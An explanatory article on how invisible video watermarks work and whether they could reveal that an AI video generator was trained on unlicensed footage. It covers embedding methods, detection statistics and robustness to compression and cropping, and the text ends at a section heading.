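# Using robust video watermarks to detect unlicensed training of AI models

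## Video watermarks and the places where a trace of training could be found

An invisible video watermark is a signal hidden in footage through small changes to its pixels. Software with the right key can detect it. Rights holders have long used such watermarks to manage licences and deter piracy, according to the review of the field in *SIGMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking AI-generated video. Some now hope a watermark could also reveal whether an AI developer trained a model on footage without a licence.

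Suppose an archive of wildlife films publishes 1,000 hours of footage on the web, with a watermark in every clip. Two years later, a company that never asked for a licence releases a video generator, a model that turns a written prompt into a short clip, and does not disclose its training data. In 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer likewise declined to confirm whether YouTube videos had been used to train its generator Sora, according to *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). YouTube creators are now suing Apple over scraping, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

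The archive wants to show that the company trained its generator on the archive's footage. A generated clip that resembles the archive's work is weak evidence, since elephants at a waterhole look much the same whoever films them. A secret pattern would be far better evidence, because footage from anyone else should not contain it.

A watermark may survive perfectly in every copy of a clip, such as one on the company's disks, and still leave no detectable trace in a model trained on that clip. Researchers call a mark *radioactive* if it does leave such a trace.

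### How a watermark differs from a logo, metadata and a fingerprint

A television channel's logo in the corner of the screen is a visible watermark, which anyone can see and therefore crop out or paint over. Metadata, such as the author's name and the licence terms, is stored beside the picture in the file. Meta's *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) points out that metadata often disappears when someone edits the video or compresses it again. An invisible watermark is part of the picture, so it goes wherever the picture goes. Designers also repeat the signal so that it can survive some damage. A mark that stays readable after ordinary processing is *robust*. Some marks are designed to break at the slightest change to reveal tampering, so they are useless to the archive.

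Content fingerprinting software computes a compact description of a clip from what the clip shows and compares it with a database of such descriptions, without embedding anything in the clip. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that fingerprints work on an archive that is already public, whereas a watermark must be added before release and doesn't help with copies that never carried it. They also note that each fingerprint lookup risks matching the wrong item, and that this risk grows as the database does.

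Watermarks can also tell identical-looking copies apart, which helps in a dispute over licences. *Digital Watermarks*, a guide from the European Union's intellectual property office (EUIPO), distinguishes marks that identify the copyright holder from marks that identify the customer who received a particular copy. If the archive also sold its elephant footage to a broadcaster, a fingerprint would match the web copy and the broadcaster's copy equally well, but a different watermark number in each would show which one the company had obtained. That could matter a good deal if the company says it bought the footage from somebody else.

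Those numbers are the watermark's *payload*, the bits it carries. Among the openly available systems that Kazempourradi and his co-authors tested, Video Seal carries 256 bits and ChunkySeal 1,024. Even 32 bits can distinguish more than four billion copies. The *key* is the secret that determines which pattern goes into the footage and what to look for afterwards. The *detector* is the software that takes a clip, applies the key and returns a score or a string of bits. A detector that returns bits will usually return some even for an unmarked clip, so they have to be compared with the expected payload. The share that match is the *bit accuracy*, and guessing gives 50%.

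### What happens to a clip on its way into a model

Before the archive's footage reaches any AI, it passes through a codec, the software that compresses video for storage and plays it back. The codec cuts each frame into blocks and predicts each block, either from its neighbours in the same frame or from a similar block in another frame, shifted to allow for motion. *P-4DGS* (2025), a paper on compressing moving 3D scenes, explains that the encoder saves space by storing the motion and the difference between the predicted and actual block instead of the block itself. The encoder then rounds off those differences, which permanently removes detail, starting with the detail viewers are least likely to notice. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *COVER* that many watermarks are hidden in that same detail.

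A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called parameters. At each step of training, software gives the model some examples, measures its error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each of the archive's clips contributes to these adjustments, along with every other clip in the collection, but the finished model does not store the clips as files. Any trace of a watermark therefore has to lie in the adjustments.

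For a video generator, the usual task during training is to remove noise. This is the *diffusion* method. The software mixes a clean example with random noise in a known proportion:

noisy example = √a × clean example + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (nothing but noise). The model estimates the noise, and its error is the squared difference between its estimate and the noise added. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a new clip remains.

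Doing this on full-size video would take a great deal of computation, so developers generally compress the video first with an *autoencoder*. Its encoder turns a clip into a much smaller array of numbers, the *latent*, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. A *latent diffusion model* learns to remove noise from latents, and the decoder turns the finished latents into video. The diffusion model therefore learns from the archive's latents and never receives its pixels, so if the encoder drops the watermark, the model cannot learn it. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, identify this as one of two ways in which image generators lose existing marks. The other is the noise that the model learns to remove.

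Some models take in video but produce only text, such as captions or answers to questions about a clip. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. One network converts a sample of the frames into numerical features, a second component translates these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. The sample can be very small, and some work suggests 16 frames for a short video and 32 for a longer one. Most of the archive's marked frames may therefore never enter such a model.

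### Where the archive could look

The most direct place to look is the company's storage. If the company still has the clips it collected, the archive's expert can run the detector on them without knowing anything about the model. In practice, the archive needs the company's consent or a court's help to get access, and the conditions can be strict. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, the parties' agreed protocol required training data to be reviewed in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. A match would show that the company held a copy of the marked footage, but it would not prove that the company trained on it, since developers also collect clips that they later filter out.

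The generator's output is much easier to reach. Anyone with an account can type prompts, collect a few thousand clips and run the detector on them. Wang and her co-authors worked under similar limits, although without a watermark. In their strictest setting, the investigator sees only generated videos and knows neither the model's parameters nor the captions paired with the training footage. To get a suitable prompt, they captioned the video in question with a public tool. The archive could do the same with its elephant footage. Guessing from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data is called *membership inference*.

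In at least one well-known case, a visible watermark turned up in generated video. In the thread *ShutterStock* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user AnTr0 complained that every video from the generator ModelScopeT2V had the word "SHUTTERSTOCK" across the middle. OSAI Index's *ModelScopeT2V* lists WebVid, a collection of stock footage, among the generator's training data. So a generator can learn a mark and reproduce it. But this mark was large, easy to see and the same in clip after clip, which made it about as easy to learn as a mark could be. The case is therefore poor evidence that a generator would learn a signal too faint for viewers to notice.

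A model that outputs only text or labels is the hardest of the three to examine, because it returns no pixels for a detector to check. The archive would have to look for a difference in behaviour, for example by submitting marked and unmarked versions of the same clip and comparing the answers. This requires at least the ability to upload video and read the replies. Song and colleagues, who used no watermark, also had to vary the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its wording is, and they acknowledge that some commercial services do not offer it. Even so, their method ranked a training video above an outside one only about 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

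Text models raise the same problem of access. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) studied how an owner could mark documents before release and later test a language model for the mark. When the model had been trained on only a little marked text, the signal in its written answers was too weak. Their test needed the model's predictions for each next word, which a public service may not provide.

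### How often a test would accuse the wrong company

The *false positive rate* is how often a test reports a mark where there is none. It can be surprisingly high. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the built-in detector of TrustMark, a watermark for still images, reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Their remedy is to test for the one payload the owner expects. If an unmarked clip yields random bits, each has an even chance of matching, and the probability that at least *k* out of *n* match is

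P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits from *n*. With a 32-bit payload, a rule that demands 30 matching bits goes wrong about once in eight million unmarked clips. With 16 bits, even a perfect match occurs by luck once in 65,536. A search through a million of the company's files would then produce about 15 false matches.

This arithmetic suits individual clips better than models. To measure directly the false positive rate of a test for training, the archive would need many generators that certainly never trained on its footage. By the benchmark's calculation, even a test that gives no false alarms needs 3,688 independent cases before the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate lies entirely below 0.1%, and nobody has that many independent video generators to test.

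Kirchenbauer and colleagues get around this with decoy keys. Their method gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model was not trained on the marked footage. Suppose the archive drew its real key at random, and now draws 999 decoys the same way, none of which it has ever used to mark footage. It scores the suspect generator's clips with all 1,000 keys, and the real key gets the fourth-highest score. If the company never trained on marked footage, the real key is no different from the decoys, so its chance of landing in the top four is 4 in 1,000, which gives a p-value of 0.004.

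If the archive decides in advance to accuse a company only when the p-value is 0.01 or lower, it will wrongly accuse 1% of the companies that never used its marked footage. The *true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate* is the share of models trained on the marked footage that the same rule detects. If it detects 70 out of 100 such models, the rate is 70%. Papers on watermarks often report this figure because a detector that flags every model trained on marked footage is useless if it also flags most of the models that weren't.

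The probability that the company trained on the footage depends partly on how plausible the accusation was before the test, so a p-value of 0.004 does not mean that the probability is 99.6%. The assumption being tested is that nothing in the training data carried the archive's key. A stranger's repost could make that assumption false as easily as deliberate scraping of the archive's website, so the p-value does not show how the footage got into the training data.

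### Marks by the footage owner and marks by the generator's maker

In much of the published work on watermarks and AI, the company that makes a generator marks its output so that people can later recognise it as artificial, which is a different task from the archive's. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic video in a machine-readable form, and since 2 December 2026 that duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had adopted invisible marking for its video generator.

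The two jobs need different methods. A survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), sorts existing methods into two main groups. Some retrain part of the generator so that everything it makes carries the mark, and others put the mark in the random noise from which generation starts. Both require control of the generator, which the archive doesn't have. Its elephant footage was filmed with a camera, so the archive can only use a method that alters finished footage.

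Researchers study radioactivity both in marks on a generator's output and in marks that owners add to their own material. *BitMark* (2025) marks the output of an image generator, trains a second model on that output, and looks for the mark in the second model's output. It reports a true positive rate of 99.7% at a 1% false positive rate. However, the generator embedded the mark as it made the images, and the second model shared its architecture, so the result is weak evidence about camera footage that an owner marked afterwards. *HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the archive's situation because its mark is meant to protect images from unauthorised training, but it covers still images, not video.

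Both kinds of mark may also appear in the same clip. When the archive tests the company's generator, the videos it collects may carry the company's watermark, and the archive's detector would then have to distinguish the faint trace of its own mark from another faint signal.

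## Embedding a mark and reading it back

Before the archive releases its elephant footage, it has to choose how to embed the mark. Two older methods need only a few lines of arithmetic. Most newer systems use trained neural networks, though many still add a faint pattern to the picture, as the oldest method does.

### Adding a faint pattern

In *additive spread spectrum* marking, the key drives a random-number generator that gives each pixel a value *w* of +1 or −1. The embedder then brightens or darkens every pixel slightly:

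marked pixel = x + a·w

Here *x* is the original brightness, on the usual scale of 0 to 255 grey levels, and *a* is the strength of the mark. The name comes from radio, where engineers spread a signal over so many frequencies that each one carries very little of its energy.

Anyone who holds the key can regenerate *w*. To test a frame, the detector multiplies each received pixel by its *w* and averages the results over all N pixels. In an unmarked frame the random signs make the contributions of the picture itself (the *host signal*) mostly cancel. The average is then close to zero, with a typical error of σ/√N, where σ is the spread, or standard deviation, of the host signal. In a marked frame each pixel also contributes a·w·w, which always equals +a because w·w is 1. If processing has left only a share *g* of the pattern, this contribution shrinks to g·a. Dividing it by the typical error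 gives the detection score:

z = g·a·√N / σ

A single frame of 640×360 pixels has a √N of 480. If the mark's strength is one grey level and σ is 10, the intact mark scores 48. (Raw footage usually varies by more than that, but a detector can reduce the variation by first subtracting a smoothed copy of the frame.) An unmarked frame would reach even a score of 5 only about once in 3.5 million tries. If only 5% of the pattern is left, the score drops to 2.4, which an unmarked frame reaches about once in 120 tries, far too often to justify accusing anyone.

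More frames help. If the errors in 100 frames were independent, averaging would shrink them tenfold and raise the score from 2.4 to 24. But neighbouring frames of an elephant at a waterhole are nearly the same picture. If the embedder uses the same pattern in each, the picture's accidental match with the pattern repeats too, and averaging cannot remove it. When the errors of any two frames have a correlation of ρ, averaging T frames multiplies the score by

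√[T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)]

With ρ = 0.1, 100 frames raise the score to about 7.3, but with ρ = 0.5 they raise it only to 3.4. Adding frames from different scenes therefore helps much more than adding frames from the same shot. Using a new pattern for every frame would make the errors independent even in a motionless shot, but the mark could flicker, and the detector would need each frame's exact position in the video.

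Cox, Kilian and Shamoon's patent *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, which goes back to a 1995 application, instead puts the pattern in the image's frequency components, which range from broad shapes to fine detail. The embedder changes the largest components, typically using about 1,000 random numbers. Compression mostly discards fine detail, so a mark in the large components is hard to remove without visibly spoiling the picture.

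The patent's detector also compares the received image with the original. This removes the host signal from the calculation and leaves only the damage done by processing. If that damage has a spread of 3 grey levels instead of 10, the weak mark in the example scores 8 instead of 2.4. The archive has its originals, so it could make this comparison for a clip from the company's disks, but not for a generated clip, which has no original.

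### Rounding to a hidden grid

When the detector has no original to subtract, the footage interferes with an additive mark, even though the embedder knew the footage exactly. Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, proposed a family of methods that use this knowledge. The embedder rounds each chosen value to one of two grids instead of adding a pattern, and the choice of grid encodes the bit.

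Suppose the *step size*, the gap between neighbouring points on a grid, is 8. The embedder rounds a pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 to carry a 0, or to the nearest point halfway between multiples, such as 92, 100 or 108, to carry a 1. A pixel at 103 therefore becomes 104 for a 0 and 100 for a 1. The detector checks which of the two grids the received value is closer to. This reading doesn't depend on the original 103, so the picture causes no interference.

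Points on the two grids are half a step apart, so the detector is certain to read the bit correctly if processing moves the value by less than a quarter of a step:

|change| < Δ/4, where Δ is the step size

With a step of 8, the limit is 2 grey levels. A larger step Δ lets the mark survive more damage but alters the picture more, since the average squared change is Δ²/12.

A bit stored in a single pixel is easily lost, so Chen and Wornell also describe a version that first combines a block of pixels into one number, much as the spread-spectrum detector does, and then rounds that number. The embedder spreads the resulting change over the whole block. They calculate that this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 28.8 decibels, or a factor of about 750, over additive spread spectrum. But the calculation assumes that the processing noise has only a thousandth of the picture's power. Once the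 noise is much larger than the step, the received value lands near either grid about equally often and the bit is lost, whereas a spread-spectrum score falls only in proportion to how much of the pattern is lost.

Rounding has another weakness that is easy to trigger by accident. If someone brightens the picture by 5%, a pixel that carried a 1 at 100 moves to 105. The nearest grid point is now 104, so the detector reads a 0. A spread-spectrum score doesn't change, because brightening multiplies the pattern and the picture by the same factor. Ordinary software makes such changes when, for example, it stretches video's common brightness range of 16–235 to 0–255, which increases the contrast by about 16%. Scagliola's *Digital watermarking methods applied to non additive channels* calls this a gain attack and lists angular quantisation among the countermeasures. That method treats a set of values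 as a point in space and rounds its angle, which stays the same when all the values are multiplied by the same factor.

### Training a network to embed and read

In both older methods, a person decides where the mark should go and which kinds of damage matter. In a learned system, training settles much of this. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, trains two networks together. The *embedder* takes a frame and a payload and produces a faint pattern. The *extractor* takes a frame, possibly a damaged one, and estimates each bit of the payload. The version in the paper carries 96 bits, and a later release carries 256.

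Each round of training starts with a batch of frames and random payloads. The embedder marks the frames with the payloads, and software then damages them. It may crop away up to 30% of the width or height, rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees, halve or double the brightness, blur the picture or compress it. The extractor tries to recover the payloads. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the extractor's errors, so the embedder gradually comes to produce patterns that survive the damage.

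On its own, this penalty would encourage visible patterns, so a second penalty grows with the squared difference between the marked and original frames. A third comes from another network, the *discriminator*, which is trained to distinguish marked frames from unmarked ones.

Changing the video less makes the mark harder to see but also harder to read. In *Pixel Seal*, the successor to Video Seal, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) addressed this by starting with an obvious mark. They trained at five times the final strength until the extractor could read the bits reliably, then added the discriminator and reduced the strength. When they started at the final strength, bit accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

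Video Seal's networks work on frames of 256×256 pixels. For larger video, the software shrinks each frame, computes the pattern, then enlarges the pattern and adds it to the original frame. In high-definition video 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel of the pattern becomes more than seven pixels wide. The mark is therefore much coarser than a pattern with a new random sign at every pixel, so resizing is less likely to erase it.

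Running the embedder on every frame would be slow, so Video Seal computes a pattern for one frame in four and copies it to the next three. Fernandez and colleagues found that copying had little effect on how well the mark survived, but it can leave a faint shadow when something moves quickly, because the pattern stays in place while the object moves. Leaving the three frames unmarked would be worse, since the mark could flicker and the extractor would have to read many frames that have no mark. Pixel Seal compromises by sharing the slow part of the computation, which handles general content, across neighbouring frames and computing fine detail for each frame separately. One setting made embedding 2.2 times faster.

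The extractor gives a soft estimate of each bit in each frame, positive for a likely 1 and negative for a likely 0. The software averages these estimates over the clip and uses the sign of each average to decide the bit. Accuracy improves with more frames, as expected from the spread-spectrum arithmetic. Fernandez and colleagues also tried weighting the frames with the strongest estimates more heavily, but under their hardest mix of damage this raised bit accuracy only from 73.0% to 74.2%.

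Meta has released Video Seal's networks, which use no secret key, so anyone can run the extractor on the archive's footage, read the payload and embed it in other footage. The archive can still use a randomly drawn payload to calculate false matches, but the payload isn't secret once the clips are public. The archive could instead train a private pair of networks. This used to take a lot of hardware; Video Seal's training, for example, used 16 graphics processors. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (Huang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports training the VidMark networks for 512×512 video with a peak of 5.89 GB of graphics memory, which many ordinary graphics cards have. VidMark was built to help mark generators' output, but it can also mark finished footage.

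The archive could also improve its extractor after releasing the clips. In the last stage of Video Seal's training, Fernandez and colleagues froze the embedder and kept training the extractor, which then read damaged marks more accurately, though the marks hadn't changed. If the archive encountered a new kind of processing, it could train its extractor further to read the marks in clips already in circulation.

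### Training against H.264 and HEVC

Compression is harder to include in training than cropping or blurring. Most footage is likely to pass through H.264 or its successor HEVC, and both codecs round numbers off. Training relies on *gradients*, which describe how much the final error would change if a given pixel changed slightly. A slight change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards, but occasionally makes the result jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the embedder. Standard codec software also doesn't calculate gradients.

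An early approach was to replace the codec with something smoother during training. Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) did this for their system RivaGAN in *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention*. Their software split a clip into frequencies, deleted up to 10% of them, starting with the highest, and rebuilt the picture. This imitates how a codec discards fine detail, but not how it predicts one frame from another. Their tests also saved the marked clips as Motion JPEG, which compresses each frame separately. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2023) say in *ItoV* that RivaGAN ignored H.264. That is a little unfair, because the training did imitate part of what a codec does, but RivaGAN's results provide little evidence about codecs that rely on motion.

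In *DVMark*, Luo and colleagues used a better imitation, a neural network trained to reproduce what a codec does to video. Because the imitation is a network, gradients pass through it to the embedder. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to HEVC in *DINVMark*. Their imitation splits the video into coarse and fine components and alters the fine ones more, as HEVC does. They trained it on pairs of clips before and after real compression, then froze it while they trained the watermark.

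The DINVMark system also uses one *invertible* network for both embedding and reading. The network combines the payload with the video when run forwards and recovers the payload when run backwards on a received clip. Ji and colleagues argue that separate networks can become mismatched, so that the embedder creates features the extractor can't read reliably.

ItoV keeps the real codec. ItoV's software picks the type of damage at random during training, and when it picks H.264, it compresses the marked clip and records how every pixel changed. It then adds these changes to the marked clip as fixed numbers, so the extractor sees exactly what H.264 would deliver, while the gradients skip the codec. Video Seal does the same:

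training clip = marked clip + fixed(compressed clip − marked clip)

Suppose a marked pixel has the value 101.3 and H.264 returns 100. Training treats the difference of −1.3 as a constant, so the gradient is computed as if raising the pixel to 101.4 would produce 100.1, when the codec would probably still return 100. The distortion therefore comes from the real codec, but the gradient is a guess. An imitation network provides a gradient that is correct for the imitation, but the embedder may learn to exploit flaws that the real codec doesn't share. Fernandez and colleagues chose the fixed-difference method because it was popular and easy to implement, which doesn't show that it produces better marks.

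They also tested when to introduce compression during training. Training on video alone failed. Training first on still images, then on a mixture of images and video with H.264 included, worked best, especially under heavy compression. But that experiment used only 16 bits, so it is better evidence about the order of training than about how much data a mark can carry.

### Strength, visibility and payload

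In the spread-spectrum formula, doubling the strength *a* doubles the score but quadruples the squared change to the picture. Engineers often express that change as the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher number means a smaller change. A pattern of ±1 grey level has a PSNR of about 48 decibels.

PSNR is a poor guide to what viewers notice because it averages over the whole picture. Souček and colleagues also compared several systems on a visibility scale fitted to a user study, where a score of 1 means that 75% of observers would notice the difference. The original Video Seal had the best PSNR, 53.7, but scored 1.07 for visibility because its few changes were concentrated in conspicuous blobs. Pixel Seal had a lower PSNR, 48.9, but was less visible, with a score of 0.34.

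Much of the improvement came from a map of where the eye is likely to miss a change. The software uses it to weaken the pattern in flat areas, such as a clear sky, and leave it stronger along edges. Without the map, visibility rose from 0.44 to 1.34 on a set of photographs, while the bits became only slightly easier to read. In the archive, an elephant's wrinkled skin can therefore hold far more of the mark than the sky above it.

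Video also needs a mark that stays steady from frame to frame. RivaGAN limits the change in any pixel to about one grey level, and ItoV adds a training penalty for marking some frames more strongly than others. Video Seal acknowledges that its marks can annoy viewers even when the quality scores are high, so the archive should watch its marked footage at full size before releasing it.

A larger payload divides the same signal among more bits. Suppose the archive splits the pixels of the earlier frame equally among 96 bits. With 5% of the pattern left, each bit has a score of only about 0.24, and the detector would read about 57 of the 96 bits (60%) correctly. Random guessing would match at least that many about 4% of the time. Testing the whole frame for a single known pattern gave a score of 2.4, which happens by chance less than 1% of the time. Testing for a single known pattern is therefore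 better than reading individual bits if the only question is whether the archive's mark is present.

When the mark has to identify an owner or a recipient, a longer payload can be worth a lower accuracy. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that 128 bits read at 90% accuracy carry about as much information as 68 bits read without error, while 64 bits read at 99% carry about as much as 59. To use that capacity, the archive would have to reserve some of the bits for error correction.

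The embedder can also work in different domains, which Ji and colleagues compare. Changing pixels is fast, but rotation or cropping often damages the mark. Changing frequency components takes more computation, but the mark usually survives compression better. VidMark, for instance, splits each frame twice into coarse and fine parts and puts its 128 bits in the coarsest. A third group of methods alters the compressed file, for example by adjusting the motion that H.264 stores for each block. These methods are fast, but compressing the video again recalculates the motion and can erase the mark. The archive should avoid them because it can't control how many times others will compress its footage.

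### One pattern for every clip, or a different one for each

Using one pattern throughout the archive makes detection easy, because the detector needs only one key and can add up weak evidence from thousands of frames, even if their source clips are unknown. But someone without the key can add up frames too. Averaging 10,000 frames from unrelated scenes would reduce the picture's contribution from 10 grey levels to about 0.1, while the pattern would stay at its full strength of 1 grey level and become easy to see. That person could then subtract the pattern from the archive's clips. They could also add it to somebody else's footage, which might lead the archive to accuse an innocent company.

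A different pattern for each clip prevents this, but the detector may then have to try them all. With 1,000 patterns, the score needed to keep the chance of any false match below one in a million rises from about 4.8 to 6.0. The higher threshold hardly matters for an intact copy, which scores 48, but it can make the detector miss a badly damaged one.

The archive could also use both, with a shared pattern to provide the first alarm and a second pattern to identify the clip. Cox and his co-inventors embedded five marks in one image, one after another, and their detector found all five. Using two patterns would change the picture somewhat more than using one. All of this concerns copies of the footage and doesn't show whether a model would learn a repeated pattern more readily than a varied one.

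### When the detector loses its place

The spread-spectrum calculation assumes that each pixel is still lined up with its own *w*. If someone shifts the picture one pixel to the right, every pixel is lined up with its neighbour's *w* instead. The signs then agree about half the time, so the contributions cancel and the expected score falls from 48 to almost zero. The detector has lost *synchronisation*, meaning that it is no longer aligned with the pattern, even though the whole pattern is still in the picture.

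A small crop, which viewers would probably not notice, can do the same. If an editor trims 2% from the width and height of the frame and stretches the rest back to 640×360, each point moves away from the centre by about 2% of its distance from it. Anything more than 25 pixels out moves by over half a pixel. Only a central patch of roughly 50×50 pixels, about 1% of the frame, stays aligned, and the score drops to around 0.5.

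One remedy is for the detector to try every shift of up to 20 pixels in each direction at 50 different scales, about 84,000 combinations, and keep the highest score. Trying so many combinations produces more accidental matches, so the threshold for a one-in-a-million false alarm rises to about 6.7. An otherwise undamaged mark still passes easily, but the mark with 5% left, which scored 7.3 over 100 fairly varied frames, would only just pass.

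A coarser pattern needs less searching. If each random sign covers a block of 8×8 pixels, a one-pixel shift lowers the score by only about an eighth. But coarse patterns are easier to see, and broad shapes in the picture interfere with them more. Some designers instead add a second signal, a *template*, whose known shape reveals how someone has rotated or resized the frame. An opponent who finds the template can remove it, leaving the detector without that information.

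The archive can also align a suspected copy with its own original. Cox and his co-inventors suggest matching at least four or nine points by hand and then reversing the distortion. This is slow for a large collection but reasonable for a few disputed clips, and it also lets the detector subtract the original.

Learned systems avoid much of the problem by spreading the payload across the frame. Video Seal's embedder turns the payload into a list of numbers and feeds the same list into every cell of a 32×32 grid covering the frame, and its extractor averages its readings across the grid's area. RivaGAN instead learns to associate particular bits with particular objects and textures, which keep their appearance when someone crops the frame, so in principle a bit can move with the object that carries it.

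This works only if training includes realistic crops. Fernandez and colleagues point out that two earlier image systems, MBRS and CIN, trained on "crops" that blacked out the outer area and left the remaining pixels in place. Both systems read the payload no better than chance when real crops and rotations moved the picture. The patent's evidence has a similar gap, because its crop test kept the central quarter of the image in place and filled in the rest from the unmarked original. Comparisons of watermarking systems should therefore check whether the crop test moved the pixels.

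## Checking that the mark survives transcoding, cropping and recompression

One of the archive's clips has probably gone through several rounds of compression before a developer collects it. The archive exports a file, a video platform compresses it again in several sizes, and somebody may download one of those versions, trim it and post it elsewhere. Decoding a video and compressing it again is called *transcoding*, and each round can weaken the mark. Before releasing 1,000 hours of footage, the archive should therefore compress, resize and trim a sample in similar ways and check that its detector still finds the mark.

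### Designing a survival test

The sample needs clips from many different shots. Kazempourradi and colleagues count results by source clip, because processed copies of one clip tend to pass or fail together. Twenty copies of the same waterhole clip are closer to one result than to twenty. If six independent clips all pass, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still reaches 46%. If 200 all pass, it reaches only 1.8%. The sample should also include footage likely to cause trouble, such as night shots, clear skies, waving grass and long takes from a fixed camera.

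Each clip should go through the test twice, once with the mark and once without. The unmarked copies are controls that give an estimate of the false positive rate. The archive should fix the payload, mark strength and detection threshold in advance, because picking a threshold after seeing the scores can make almost any watermark look good.

Some of the processing can happen on the archive's own computers, where it controls every setting. A reasonable set would include:

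- compression with H.264, HEVC, VP9 and AV1 (the last two are also common on the web), each at a mild, a medium and a severe setting
- resizing to a half and a quarter of the original width
- crops that keep 90%, 75% and 50% of each side, some of them off-centre
- a lower frame rate, such as 15 frames a second instead of 30, and a faster playback speed
- combinations, such as a crop followed by shrinking and compression

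Halving the frame rate usually drops every second frame. This hardly affects a detector that averages one pattern over the whole clip, but a detector that looks for a particular pattern in frame 240 would now be checking what used to be frame 480.

Combinations of steps matter because a mark that is barely readable after one step may not survive the next. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, notes that heavy compression combined with a geometric change still breaks many systems.

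The archive should also upload marked and unmarked clips to real platforms and download every version offered. A platform's exact processing is hard to reproduce locally and can change without notice, so the archive should date its results. The two newest sets of measurements, the October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and his co-authors and the September 2026 tests of the COVER watermark, rely on local processing instead.

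The computer that runs the detector can also affect the decoded bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same 13 files on a Linux server and an Apple laptop, and the results for two of the files differed by one or two bits out of 256. They traced the difference to the software step that converts the video's colours before detection. Two bits will rarely change a verdict, but in a dispute the experts on both sides should use the same conversion.

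### Compression at mild and severe settings

H.264, HEVC and AV1 have a quality setting called the *constant rate factor* (CRF). A higher number means stronger compression and a smaller file, but the numbers aren't comparable between codecs. VP9 has a similar setting called CQ.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested Video Seal, Pixel Seal and ChunkySeal on six high-definition clips of 2.5 seconds each. They first saved the marked clips losslessly, so that any damage came from the processing under test. After H.264 compression at CRF 23, a common default, Pixel Seal at its normal strength averaged 98.4% bit accuracy and Video Seal averaged 98.6%. Some clips had lower accuracy, with Pixel Seal falling to 94.9% on a clip of a running crowd and Video Seal to 92.2% on a clip called *aspen*. ChunkySeal, which carries four times as many bits, averaged 89.1% and fell to 65.2% on its worst clip.

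Cao and colleagues tested much stronger compression. COVER, their autoencoder-based system, adds an 8-bit payload to the clip's latent and decodes the result into a marked video. To read the payload, it encodes the received video back into a latent. During training, they imitated codecs with rounding, blocky artefacts, blur, resizing and loss of colour detail. They used real codecs only in the final test, on 500 AI-generated clips. The table gives the bit accuracy, in percent, for COVER and for Video Seal, which can also mark finished footage.

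| Codec | Settings, mild to severe | Video Seal | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 | CRF 23, 35, 45 | 94.2, 62.1, 50.5 | 99.7, 98.0, 85.3 |
| HEVC | CRF 26, 40, 50 | 86.4, 55.2, 50.2 | 99.7, 96.4, 73.7 |
| VP9 | CQ 35, 45, 55 | 88.7, 77.0, 62.1 | 99.5, 98.4, 94.6 |
| AV1 | CRF 45, 55, 63 | 67.5, 60.0, 51.3 | 98.9, 97.2, 83.2 |

Video Seal's figures show that as a watermark is lost, the extractor still returns a full string of bits at every setting, but its accuracy gradually falls to 50%.

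A figure far below 50% points to a different problem. In the same experiment VideoMark, a system that marks clips while a generator makes them, scored as low as 0.4%. If a reader were wrong 99.6% of the time, swapping its 0s and 1s would make it 99.6% accurate. More probably the measurement was faulty, or failed readings counted as zero. Cao and colleagues treat VideoMark's figures as a lower limit on its performance.

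The comparison with Video Seal needs some care too. At H.264 CRF 23, Video Seal scored 94.2% in Cao's test and 98.6% in the benchmark. One likely reason is that Cao's clips were only 256×256 pixels and 16 frames long, which left fewer pixels and frames to carry each bit. In the benchmark's tests on still images, most of the learned watermarks also did worst on the smallest pictures. But Video Seal's picture quality also differed greatly, with a PSNR of 30.6 decibels in Cao's test and 46.2 in the benchmark, so the two teams may have run it quite differently.

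COVER's robustness comes with two drawbacks. Its payload is only 8 bits, so about one in 256 unmarked clips will match it perfectly by chance. The marked clips also have a PSNR of 28.3 decibels, below the 30 that Fritz suggests as a rough minimum for acceptable images. That corresponds to a typical change of about 10 grey levels, although much of it comes from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the clip rather than the mark. A wildlife archive that sells its footage on picture quality would probably find this loss of quality too great.

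Cao's team trained COVER with a penalty for putting the mark in fine detail. Removing the penalty lowered average bit accuracy by 2.6 points and the worst result by 5.0. This finding is useful for other systems too, and it supports the older advice to put a mark in the coarser parts of the picture.

### Making the mark stronger

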